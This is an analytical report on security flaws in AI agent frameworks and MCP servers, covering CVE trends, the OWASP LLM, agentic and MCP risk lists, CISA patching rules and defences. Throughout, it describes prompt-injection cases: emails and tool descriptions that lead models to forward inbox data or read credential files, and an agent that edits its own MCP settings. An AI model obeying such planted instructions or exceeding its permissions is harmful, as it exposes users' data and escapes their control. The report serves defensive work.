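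The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find. The conditions include reproducible evidence and a human check. The companies must also leave out flaws that strangers can reach only in an unsupported installation or one with little real-world relevance. This should reduce the number of trivial records, but it could exclude some important MCP flaws, because developers often intend an MCP server for one person's laptop and users put it on the internet anyway.

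### What the National Vulnerability Database now analyses

A new CVE record may contain little more than a description and a list of affected versions. For years, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added a severity score and product details to each one. NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the database, announced in April that it could no longer do this for every record. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

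Since 15 April 2026, the NVD has prioritised flaws that are in CISA's KEV catalogue, affect US federal systems or occur in software that the government classes as critical, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). The NVD still lists all other records but marks them as lowest priority. NIST also moved unprocessed records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email to request an analysis of a particular record.

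A small MCP server is unlikely to belong to any of the three groups before attackers exploit it. If its developer is not a numbering authority, MITRE may issue the record, and it often leaves out the severity score and weakness type because adding them takes time. MITRE reasons that such software usually has few users and that its flaws tend to be less risky. That reasoning is sensible for software in general, but an MCP server with only one corporate user may control that company's production database.

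Software update tools that sort flaws by severity score may put a record with no score at the bottom of the list or leave it out. The NVD has stopped routinely adding its own score when the numbering authority has already given one, so readers will see fewer disagreements like the one over Anthropic's Git server, where a second score showed how much the first depended on its assumptions.

### Worse software or closer inspection

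CVE totals can change for reasons unrelated to software quality. In November 2025, the monthly total was 25% lower than a year earlier. In *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*, Gooding (2025) attributes the drop to a few large publishers of CVE records, including Patchstack, which had slowed down while it moved to a new internal system. Neither this drop nor the rise in 2026 is strong evidence that software quality changed.

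Closer inspection explains much of the growth in MCP CVEs. One scanner found flaws that received 67 CVE numbers, and those flaws were in the code before the scan. The amount of MCP software also grew quickly, so the number of flaws could rise even if the average server improved. To find out whether quality is changing, researchers would have to repeat the same tests on comparable samples of servers over several years, and the protocol is too new for that.

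At the CVE Program's forum, Gamblin argued that CVE is a system for naming flaws and that its growth partly reflects better reporting. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence added that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers use. Both recommend judging risk by which flaws are exploited rather than by how many are published. This approach works better for software that decoys can imitate, such as Langflow, than for a library or a private MCP server.

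## How the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications classifies these flaws

A CVE record describes one flaw in one product. Developers designing an agent need a more general list of mistakes to look for before anyone has reported them. The best-known lists come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. An OWASP Top 10 ranks ten broad risks and suggests defences, so that a team with limited time knows where to start. The original list covers web applications.

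The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software that includes a language model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the August 2026 edition as the third. According to OWASP (2026), people downloaded it more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours.

### The 2026 list

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the new order and the changes since 2025:

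| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Input that changes a model's behaviour against the developer's intentions |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Confidential data that leaves through an unauthorized channel |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | A model that can do more than its task requires |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Unsafe software, models or data from other suppliers |
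| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Tampering with what a model learns |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use of computing power and money |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong answers that people or programs act on |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Disclosure of instructions and tool details that users should not see |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search systems that find documents for a model |
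| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Software that trusts a model's output without checking it |

Invicti calls the rise of Excessive Agency the biggest on the list, but Unbounded Consumption rose further, by four places.

A risk can fall in the ranking without shrinking. Improper Output Handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told the security company ReversingLabs that the entry fell only because the risks above it had become more urgent.

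### Entries that matter for agent software

Prompt Injection now explicitly includes instructions hidden in images and audio, and instructions an attacker plants in an agent's memory, which can affect every later session that reads them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo points out that, unlike a database, a language model can't receive instructions and data separately. Developers can largely avoid SQL injection with care, but the same isn't true of prompt injection, although Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recalls that the two at first seemed comparable. OWASP therefore advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit the damage a fooled model can do.

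Excessive Agency covers damaging actions taken by an LLM application. OWASP attributes it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry from the previous edition, illustrates these causes with an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. It only needs to read messages, but its developer chose a plugin that can also send them. An attacker can then send the user an email containing instructions for the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

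Each cause has its own remedy. Using a plugin that can only read email removes the extra function. If the developer keeps the original plugin, a login limited to reading removes the extra permission, because the mail service will block sending. If the assistant needs to send email, the user can approve each message, which reduces the assistant's autonomy. Limiting the number of messages per hour would only reduce the damage.

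Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high rank of Excessive Agency. In his view, an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it can make it less secure. He may be right about agents that maintain software, but that is no reason to let an email summariser send messages, or to let an agent that answers sales questions use a database account that can delete tables.

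Supply Chain covers two different problems. In one, somebody tampers with a component or replaces it with a malicious copy, as the publisher of `postmark-mcp` did. In the other, an honest supplier makes a mistake, and every product that contains the component inherits the flaw, as Red Hat's assistant did from LangChain. SC Media notes that the 2026 entry also covers third-party models, training data and adapters (small additions that adjust a model for a particular task).

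The Sensitive Information Disclosure category covers a result that many different mistakes can cause. Typically, according to Infosecurity Magazine, users enter confidential data into a model and that data later appears in someone's conversation. The intruder who copied API keys from Sysdig's Langflow decoy exploited a flaw in the server's code instead, without querying the model.

Improper Output Handling concerns the software that receives a model's output. The output may be an answer on a screen, a database query or the arguments of a tool call. If the software passes it to a dangerous operation unchecked, anyone who can influence the model can influence that operation. The 2026 entry adds two less obvious destinations:

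- **Terminals.** A terminal treats certain character sequences as commands, for example to move the cursor or change the colour of text. A model's output can contain these sequences.
- **Programs that load links automatically.** If a chat window fetches every image that a model mentions, an attacker can get the model to put private data in an image's address. The window then sends the data to the attacker's server.

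Two more entries relate more narrowly to MCP. Hidden Context Exposure includes tool descriptions and schemas, which open MCP servers return to anyone who requests them. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this material and to keep credentials out of it. Unbounded Consumption includes using stolen credentials to run up someone else's bill, which is one reason attackers search Langflow servers for model providers' keys.

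### How OWASP ranked the risks

For earlier editions, OWASP relied on the judgement of people who build, attack or defend these systems. Hundreds of them took part again in 2026, but this time OWASP also compared their vote with a record of what had gone wrong.

The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built text classifiers to sort the records by risk. Of these records, 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail to be assigned to a risk. Wilson told ReversingLabs that in three years this was the first time the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

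The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the vote, but they considered a quarter enough to move an entry noticeably if the two sources differed widely.

The practitioner vote and the incident data largely matched on Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency. They differed most on Misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. It finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025. OWASP argues that wrong answers matter more than they used to because software now acts on them. Invicti gives the example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a serious vulnerability that a coding assistant reported but that doesn't exist.

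### Why prompt injection stayed first

Practitioners rank prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect" in which companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the incident count understates the risk.

If OWASP had used a weighted average of the two sets of ranks, prompt injection would probably have lost first place. A risk ranked first in the vote and eleventh in the data would average 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), behind a risk ranked second in both, which would average 2. The project leaders say the weighting determined every final rank, so they presumably combined scores that reflect how far ahead each risk was. A large enough lead in the vote could then outweigh a poor result in the data.

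The defence effect is plausible but hard to test, because a low count could also come from a lack of interest among attackers or from databases that don't record this type of attack. The last explanation is especially likely, because a prompt injection usually gets a CVE number only if it exposes a fault in a particular product.

Experiments support prompt injection's top rank better than the incident count does. In Sun and colleagues' tests, prompts alone triggered the code flaws in most of the vulnerable MCP servers, so a model does little to protect the code it calls.

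### What vulnerability databases count as an incident

Invicti describes the 7,714 records as actual security incidents, but most vulnerability records describe a flaw rather than an attack. For example, many of the flaws VIPER-MCP found received CVE numbers and would look like incidents in a collection built from CVE records, although the researchers triggered them only in their own tests.

A separate public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, counts published vulnerabilities, demonstrated attacks and security testers' findings as incidents, along with real breaches. It includes CVE records found by searching for 56 keywords, and an entry for every type of test in garak, NVIDIA's program for finding weaknesses in language models. There is no sign that OWASP used this dataset, but any collection with such rules grows when researchers publish more, even if attackers do nothing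 new.

OWASP's choice of databases affects the order of the risks. A wrong answer almost never qualifies for a CVE record, so Misinformation's high incident rank probably comes mainly from the database of AI harms. With a larger share of CVE records, faults in code would have ranked higher.

In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security company Mend.io infers from the gap between the vote and the incident data that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The data can't support this because they count incidents without measuring what each one cost. One theft of a cloud administrator's key may do more harm than hundreds of wrong answers.

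Vulnerability databases also miss many of the problems that OWASP's researchers emphasise. SC Media reports that the researchers reviewed incidents from the first quarter of 2026 and traced many risks to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and poor design rather than traditional software bugs. Customers' configuration mistakes rarely get a CVE number, so the 25% of the ranking based on incidents probably gives them too little weight.

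### One flaw from each case

The table applies the 2026 entries to flaws from the 2025 and 2026 cases. A good fit means the entry describes the mistake itself. A partial fit means it describes only some ways of exploiting the flaw, or only part of the problem. A weak fit means it identifies the faulty component but not what is wrong with it.

| Flaw | Technical cause | Closest LLM Top 10 entry | Fit |
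|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | A public endpoint runs code that a stranger supplies | Supply Chain | Weak |
| n8n, CVE-2026-21858 | A form accepts the visitor's own list of uploaded files | Supply Chain | Weak |
| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | The library reloads untrusted data as trusted objects | Improper Output Handling | Good if the data comes from a model |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Ordinary users choose a command that the server runs | Supply Chain | Weak |
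| Windsurf, CVE-2026-30615 | The agent changes its own MCP settings without approval | Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency | Good |
| Apache Pinot server, CVE-2026-49257 | No login by default, with a powerful database account behind it | Excessive Agency | Partial |
| nginx-ui, CVE-2026-33032 | One of two endpoints lacks the login check | Supply Chain | Weak |
| Google MCP Toolbox, CVE-2026-14540 | The server follows redirects into a private network | Improper Output Handling | Partial |
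| Anthropic's Git server, CVE-2025-68144 | The server passes a version name to Git, which can read it as an option | Improper Output Handling | Good |
| `mcp-remote`, CVE-2025-6514 | A hostile server's login address runs as a command | Supply Chain | Partial |
| Open customer management server, CVE-2025-61510 | Anyone who connects can query the records | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Partial |
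| `postmark-mcp`, no CVE number | The publisher added a line that copies every email | Supply Chain | Good |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Pinot flaw could also go under Supply Chain, because a company that installs the server receives the unsafe default from StarTree. An attack on Google's Toolbox fits Improper Output Handling only if a model supplies the harmful path. If a person sends it directly, only Supply Chain applies.

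### Ordinary web flaws on a list about models

Many of the worst flaws in the table have little to do with language models. A missing login check and a function that runs untrusted code are ordinary web flaws that belong on the original OWASP list. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* draws the same distinction. The web list covers injection, authentication, access control and the unsafe reloading of saved data, while the LLM list covers model behaviour, training, context, tools and autonomous actions.

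The LLM list would then cover such flaws only indirectly, through Supply Chain for the vulnerable component and Excessive Agency for the amount of damage it can do. The cases support the Supply Chain part of this argument. A company that runs Langflow got the flawed code from somebody else, so Supply Chain applies, and the usual advice to keep an inventory and install updates would help. But the entry doesn't help Langflow's own developers in the same way, because they wrote the public build endpoint and needed to know that it should not accept a workflow from a visitor. The same goes for the developers of nginx-ui.

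Infosecurity Magazine describes Excessive Agency as a vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. Strictly speaking, the entry does not apply to an exposed Pinot server, because a stranger can call the query tool without any model. Its remedies can still reduce the damage from this web flaw, since a database account that can read only one table limits a stranger as well as a model.

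The argument also omits Improper Output Handling, which directly covers some unsafe code execution. The bytebot flaw is ordinary command injection, but the harmful text arrives as model output, which is the situation the entry describes. The same applies to Anthropic's Git server and most of the flaws VIPER-MCP found.

OWASP ranks this entry last, although it is the one closest to the code that MCP server teams write. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to what those teams should address first. It may be reasonable for LLM applications as a whole, which include chatbots that can't call any tools.

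A review based on the LLM list alone could therefore miss an open endpoint. The reviewer would ask whether the framework is up to date, what the agent may do and what happens to its output, but might never try to call each endpoint without logging in. OWASP partly addresses this gap in an appendix that maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including the CWE catalogue. A developer can look up the weakness types there and search the code for them.

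### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) released a companion list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. In the blog post *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, write that they had already covered Excessive Agency but felt they had to go deeper into systems that plan and act by themselves.

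OWASP is also preparing a list for MCP. The two appear side by side here:

| Number | Agentic Applications | MCP, beta version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent Goal Hijack | Token Mismanagement and Secret Exposure |
| 2 | Tool Misuse | Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep |
| 3 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Tool Poisoning |
| 4 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Software Supply Chain Attacks and Dependency Tampering |
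| 5 | Unexpected Code Execution | Command Injection and Execution |
| 6 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads |
| 7 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Insufficient Authentication and Authorization |
| 8 | Cascading Failures | Lack of Audit and Telemetry |
| 9 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Shadow MCP Servers |
| 10 | Rogue Agents | Context Injection and Over-Sharing |

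Three entries on the agentic list add to how the LLM list classifies MCP flaws. Tool Misuse covers an agent using a legitimate tool harmfully, such as a shop's support agent emailing one customer's address to another. The LLM list classifies the same event under Prompt Injection, for the cause, and Excessive Agency, for the access that made it possible.

The agentic supply chain entry covers components an agent picks up while running. A conventional software inventory lists the software a company installed and its versions, but an MCP server can change its tool descriptions later, as in the Deadbugz campaign.

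Unexpected Code Execution is the closest match for several of the code flaws. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe it as ordinary language leading to remote code execution, and cite a flaw in AutoGPT, an early agent program. The Windsurf flaw fits well because the attack began with text on a web page. The Langflow flaw fits less well because attackers send Python code directly, so no agent has to interpret anything.

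### The MCP Top 10

Of OWASP's three AI lists, only the MCP list has an entry that plainly describes a missing login. The entry, Insufficient Authentication and Authorization, applies when MCP servers, tools or agents fail to verify identities or enforce access controls. It covers the Pinot server, the second nginx-ui endpoint, the many open servers that internet scans have found, and the second Apache Doris flaw, which concerned authorization rather than login.

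Command Injection and Execution covers agents that build commands, scripts or API calls from untrusted input without proper checks, as happened in bytebot. Shadow MCP Servers are installations that a company's security staff have not approved, often set up by developers for an experiment and left with default passwords or open interfaces. This entry is about management rather than code, and CVE alerts can't solve the problem because a company won't connect a new CVE record with a server it doesn't know about.

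No entry is named after path traversal or server-side request forgery, although both are common in MCP servers. A reviewer could put server-side request forgery under Command Injection and Execution, whose description mentions API calls.

In late November 2026 the list was still in beta, the third of five planned phases, although its entries carry the year 2025. OWASP promises in the introduction to cover topics such as "model misbinding" and "covert channel abuse", but neither appears as an entry. OWASP may still rename, merge or reorder the ten entries, so a company that bases its internal reporting on the entry numbers may have to redo it.

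### Whether several lists are better than one

Someone securing a single agent could now consult OWASP's web, LLM, agentic and MCP lists, and Mend.io points to a further OWASP Top 10 for agent skills. Much of their content overlaps. The LLM, agentic and MCP lists all include supply chain risks. Prompt injection has its own entry on the LLM and MCP lists, and on the agentic list it is the main route to Agent Goal Hijack. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate Agent Goal Hijack with hidden prompts that turned office assistants into tools for stealing data.

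Overlap between entries makes incidents harder to count and compare. The agentic list's leaders use an attack on GitHub's MCP server as their example of a supply chain vulnerability. In that attack, instructions in a public bug report led an agent to reveal data from private repositories. Another analyst could just as reasonably classify it as Agent Goal Hijack or Tool Misuse. If two companies file the same event under different entries, their statistics will differ even though the security problem is the same.

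The term "supply chain" causes similar confusion within a single list. Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026* lists both a supply chain breach involving LiteLLM and the exploitation of Flowise through CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in its handling of custom MCP configurations. A company that uses Flowise could label both events Supply Chain, but it would need to respond to the breach by checking whether it had installed a tampered component, and to the Flowise flaw by updating a genuine one.

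OWASP separates the lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application. The agentic list covers a model that acts, calling tools, keeping memory between sessions and affecting other systems. OWASP says that neither list covers everything and that many organisations need both. A combined list of ten would have to drop some risks or make the entries even broader. Poisoned training data and forged messages between agents, for example, have different causes and often concern different teams.

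The boundary is less clear in practice. One Langflow server can host a simple chatbot and an agent that updates a database, so both lists would apply to the same machine, and its missing login check is equally dangerous in either case. Mend.io suggests ignoring the lists at first and asking three questions about each AI component:

- Can it call tools or other systems?
- Does it keep information between sessions?
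- What can it write to, and what depends on that?

These questions are a sensible place to start because the answers describe the actual installation. They don't cover who can reach the component, so a team would have to add that question itself. Reachability determined the outcome in most of the Langflow, Pinot and nginx-ui attacks.

OWASP has tried to make the lists easier to use together. It published a crosswalk between its guidance and other security frameworks, and in September 2026 it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcing rules while an agent runs. OWASP also publishes quarterly incident reviews, and the one for July to September 2026 lists each incident under both the LLM and agentic categories, with CVE numbers where they exist. A reader who disagrees with a category can use the CVE number to find the advisory and see which line of code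 was at fault.

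## What reduces the risk

OWASP's lists help a team name a risk, but the team still has to decide what to change. It can restrict who can reach the software, install updates that remove known flaws, or limit the software's permissions. Restricting access and permissions also helps against flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Taking agent builders off the public internet

Only people who build workflows need the editor in Langflow or n8n. If the owner moves it to a private network that staff must join first, outsiders can't send it requests from the internet, so they can't directly exploit even an undiscovered flaw. The editor's own login protects less because it is part of the same software, and Langflow's CVE-2026-93680 let attackers bypass it. With a separate login service in front of the server, an attacker must also defeat a second program.

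The same server often runs public chatbots and forms that must stay reachable. A proxy can forward only the addresses that visitors need and block the rest. This would hide many of Langflow's flawed endpoints, but not the public build endpoint or n8n's form, because visitors need them. An owner who wants to keep such features can run them on a second server that holds few credentials.

A private network doesn't stop attacks that arrive through a user's browser or through text that a model reads.

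### What the MCP specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, keeps authorization optional. HTTP servers "should" follow its OAuth rules, while STDIO servers should take credentials from the environment. A developer can therefore publish an MCP server without a login and still comply with the specification, which helps explain why internet scans find so many open servers.

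The rules are stricter for servers that support authorization. A server must check that each access token was issued for that server, so a token for a weather service can't open a customer database. The client must send the token with every request and never put it in a web address.

Tokens can also carry limited permissions, called scopes. When a client first calls without a token, the server should specify the required scope, such as `files:read`. If the agent later has to write a file, the server rejects the request and specifies the additional scope, and the client requests a new token. That request should also include the client's earlier scopes. As a result, a long-running agent can accumulate permissions that it needed only once.

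Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorization in the July revision and stresses that none is a new concept. Two of the revision's changes address flaws that researchers had found in practice:

- **Credentials stay with one login service.** Model Context Protocol (2026) now forbids clients to reuse credentials with a different authorization server. The Python SDK flaw let a hostile server collect credentials in this way.
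- **Open registration is on its way out.** The specification deprecates dynamic client registration, the most common source of flaws in Zhou and colleagues' tests. In the preferred method, an application identifies itself by a web address where it publishes its details. An attacker can publish such details too, but the address gives the login page a domain name to show the user.

Login services may keep the old method for compatibility, so existing flaws won't disappear with the new text.

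### Inventories and pinned versions

A team can't update an MCP server it doesn't know about. A useful inventory includes libraries inside other products, servers the company wrote itself, and the credentials each server holds. After a break-in, the team can use the credential list to see which keys to replace.

Pinning means naming the exact version of a program to install, which many MCP configurations don't do. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a security test whose configuration starts Anthropic's Filesystem server and `mcp-remote` through the launcher `npx` without a version number. A fresh installation then gets the publisher's latest release. A company that had pinned `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would not have received the line of code that copied its emails.

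However, pinning also preserves old flaws. A team that pinned `mcp-remote` to 0.1.15 would have kept that version's command injection flaw until someone updated the pin. Pinning also has no effect on a remote server, whose operator can change the tools at any time.

### CISA's directive BOD 26-04

Few organisations can install every update at once, so they need a rule for what comes first. CISA issued one on 10 June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is compulsory for civilian agencies of the US federal government and sets the deadline for each repair by four questions:

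- Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to seven cases:

| In KEV | Other answers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
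| Yes | Total control, and exposed or automatable or both | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Exposed and automatable, partial control | 3 days |
| Yes | At most one of exposed, automatable and total control | 14 days |
| No | Exposed, automatable and total control | 3 days |
| No | Exposed, and either automatable or total control | 14 days |
| No | Exposed only, or automatable but not exposed | 60 days |
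| No | Neither exposed nor automatable | Next major upgrade |

Federal patching deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA tried the new rule on one agency's vulnerabilities and found that about 1% needed fixing within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026.

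Taking a server off the internet can extend an agency's deadline for repairing a flaw from three days to 60. This applies if the flaw is automatable, gives total control and is not in KEV. If such a flaw is in KEV, the deadline is three days either way.

### Three days against 20 hours

Attackers tried to exploit Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 on decoy servers about 20 hours after the advisory appeared. CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog a week later. Even if the new rule's three-day deadline had started on the day of the advisory, an agency that used all three days would have left an exposed server open for two days after the first attack. Langflow also didn't release a working fix until four weeks after the advisory.

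Mondaq's legal analysis *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It objects that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch or that attackers use before CISA lists them. Langflow's flaw had no patch, and attackers used it before CISA listed it.

Chris Butera of CISA told Federal News Network that CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because it believes agencies can meet the three-day deadline. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can. CISA had already begun to set short deadlines before December. DiMolfetta (2026) reported one such order on a Tuesday in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

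FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, lets a provider block the attack first, for example by making the flaw unreachable from the internet. A provider that does this does not have to fully repair the flaw by the short deadline. Providers must also assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. This is sensible for agent frameworks, since an AI agent has already searched for Langflow servers and tried a downloaded exploit on one.

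The most urgent cases also require a search for intruders, because an attacker may break in before the system is patched. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, summarises CISA's recommended schedule. Staff should determine the scope within two hours of the KEV listing, then save the data in the machine's memory before installing the patch, because that data is lost when the machine is powered off. They should finish a report within 72 hours.

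### Flaws that the deadlines treat as minor

CISA states that it publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE record, but Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of records have the ratings for automation and control. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing ratings, but an agency can easily check the claim against the records for its own software. Where the ratings are missing, the agency has to assess the flaw itself.

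The exposure question fits publicly reachable Langflow servers better than tools on a laptop. CERT/CC counts a system as exposed if untrusted people can access it through a public network. Anthropic's Git server on a developer's laptop probably doesn't qualify, although an attacker's text can reach it through the model. Unless a flaw in that server is listed in KEV or automatable, the agency may leave it unpatched until the next major upgrade.

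Like a CVSS score, the question about control covers the vulnerable software and the information on its system, but not the database or cloud account that the software can use elsewhere. A company that uses CISA's table for agent software would benefit from adding a question about stored credentials.

Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) quotes CISA as explaining that attackers inside a network often use weak configurations and valid credentials instead of product flaws. CISA recommends secure settings, separate network segments and phishing-resistant logins. An agent framework stores valid credentials, so these measures matter at least as much for it as the patching deadline.

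### One database flaw with two different accounts

If the online shop's order-lookup tool had the same flaw as the Apache Doris server, an attacker could add a complete SQL statement to the tool's query. The tool might connect to the database with an administrator account, or with one that can only read the orders table.

| What the attacker tries | Administrator account | Read-only account for one table |
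|---|---|---|
| Read every customer's orders | Works | Works |
| Read payment records and staff passwords | Works | Fails |
| Change prices or mark orders as paid | Works | Fails |
| Delete tables | Works | Fails |
| Create a new account for later use | Works | Fails |
| Run commands on the database machine | Works on some databases | Fails |
| Slow the database with heavy queries | Works | Works, unless the shop limits them |

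The second shop still has a data breach, because the table may contain thousands of names and addresses. It can reduce the amount of data exposed by giving the account a view of the table, which is a saved query that returns only the columns the agent needs.

Restricting access in the database is safer than relying on checks in the MCP server. The Pinot and Doris servers checked queries in the same program the attacker was misusing. The database itself enforces an account's permissions, so a flaw in the MCP server doesn't remove them.

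Read-only access can be harmful, as the forged n8n login showed, so the account should not be able to read anything that contains keys or passwords.

Using separate, limited accounts takes more work than using one powerful account for everything. If the shop later wants the agent to issue refunds, someone must create another account that can do only that. But the shop does this once per tool, while it has to install updates for as long as it uses the software.

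### Isolated processes and short-lived credentials

An MCP server running in its own container or virtual machine can access only the files its owner gives it. The owner can also limit its outgoing connections, for example to the shop's database. This limit would have blocked the downloads and the theft of keys on the Langflow decoys, unless the intruders found another route. It can also keep a tool that fetches web pages from contacting the cloud metadata service.

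Isolation doesn't protect what is inside the container, including the environment variables that hold a STDIO server's credentials. Each server should therefore run separately and receive only its own credentials.

Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, so a key that an attacker finds in an old log or backup no longer works. They offer less protection against an attacker who acts immediately, as the visitor to the AWS decoy did. An intruder who stays on the server can also collect each new credential as it arrives.

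Long tasks make short token lifetimes harder to maintain. Tabata notes that agents may keep working long after the user has left, and expects them to rely more on refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens. Someone who steals a refresh token may also be able to exchange it for access tokens. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to keep refresh tokens confidential and allows the login service to decline to issue them.

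### Human approval and the test of seven clients

A person can stop a harmful tool call if the approval window shows what the call will do. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested how well seven MCP clients support this by connecting them to their own malicious server and making ordinary requests. The server's tools tried to read secret files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a script.

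The file attack used a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description included instructions for the model to first read files containing credentials and pass their contents in an extra argument called `sidenote`. In Cursor, a code editor, the model followed these instructions, and the user saw only a request to add numbers.

| Client | Attacks prevented | Partly successful | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
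| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. These percentages are less precise than they look, because each client faced only four attacks and the rates depend on whether partial successes count. Five of the seven clients score 0% if partial successes don't count. If they do, Claude Desktop's rate is 25% and Langflow's is 75%. Deciding what is "partial" takes judgement. Claude Desktop received that label because the logging tool never ran by itself but the user could still run it by asking for it. The researchers also acknowledge that their severity scores for the underlying threats are subjective.

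The researchers conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their set-up can't establish this because Cursor used its default selection of models while Claude Desktop used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also attribute several of the prevented attacks to a model's refusal, so the same client might do much worse with another model. They rated sandboxing from product documentation without testing it, and all the versions they evaluated are now a year old.

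The results are still good evidence that approval can fail. Some clients showed a call's arguments only if the user scrolled sideways, which could hide stolen data. People who approve dozens of harmless calls a day also stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue, and more approval prompts make this worse. A team can reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, sending data outside the company or changing the agent's own tools, and let narrow read-only calls run without it.

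Developers can also remove an agent's ability to change its own tools. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says that an agent built in its Copilot Studio can't add an action until someone republishes the agent. A similar rule would have blocked the Windsurf attack, in which the agent edited its own MCP settings.

### Gateways, scanners and the Agent Control Standard

Some products check tool calls or servers automatically. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of MCP defences, lists Lasso Security's MCP-Gateway, a proxy that applies one set of access rules to traffic between clients and servers. It also lists MCP-Shield, which scans servers and configurations for hidden instructions. A gateway can give a company one place to require logins and record calls, but only for traffic that passes through it. A developer who starts a STDIO server on a laptop may bypass the gateway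 without noticing.

Independent evidence about these tools is more useful than a description of what they should do. For example, when Ananto and colleagues ran the scanner VIPER-MCP, it missed a flaw and raised false alarms. A clean scan is therefore a poor reason to give a server more access.

OWASP intends the Agent Control Standard to extend its guidance on agent risks towards "practical runtime enforcement". Steve Wilson says the broader aim is to put enforceable limits on what AI can access, decide and do. OWASP's announcement reports no trials of the standard, so its value in practice is unknown.

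### Upkeep for small projects

Much of this work falls on open-source maintainers, who have to review reports, release fixes and follow changes in MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, expected most servers that only look up information to need modest changes for the July revision, but servers that depend on sessions, long-running tasks or remote HTTP connections faced a broader review. Model Context Protocol (2026) introduced a formal deprecation policy with the same release, which should give maintainers more warning of future changes.

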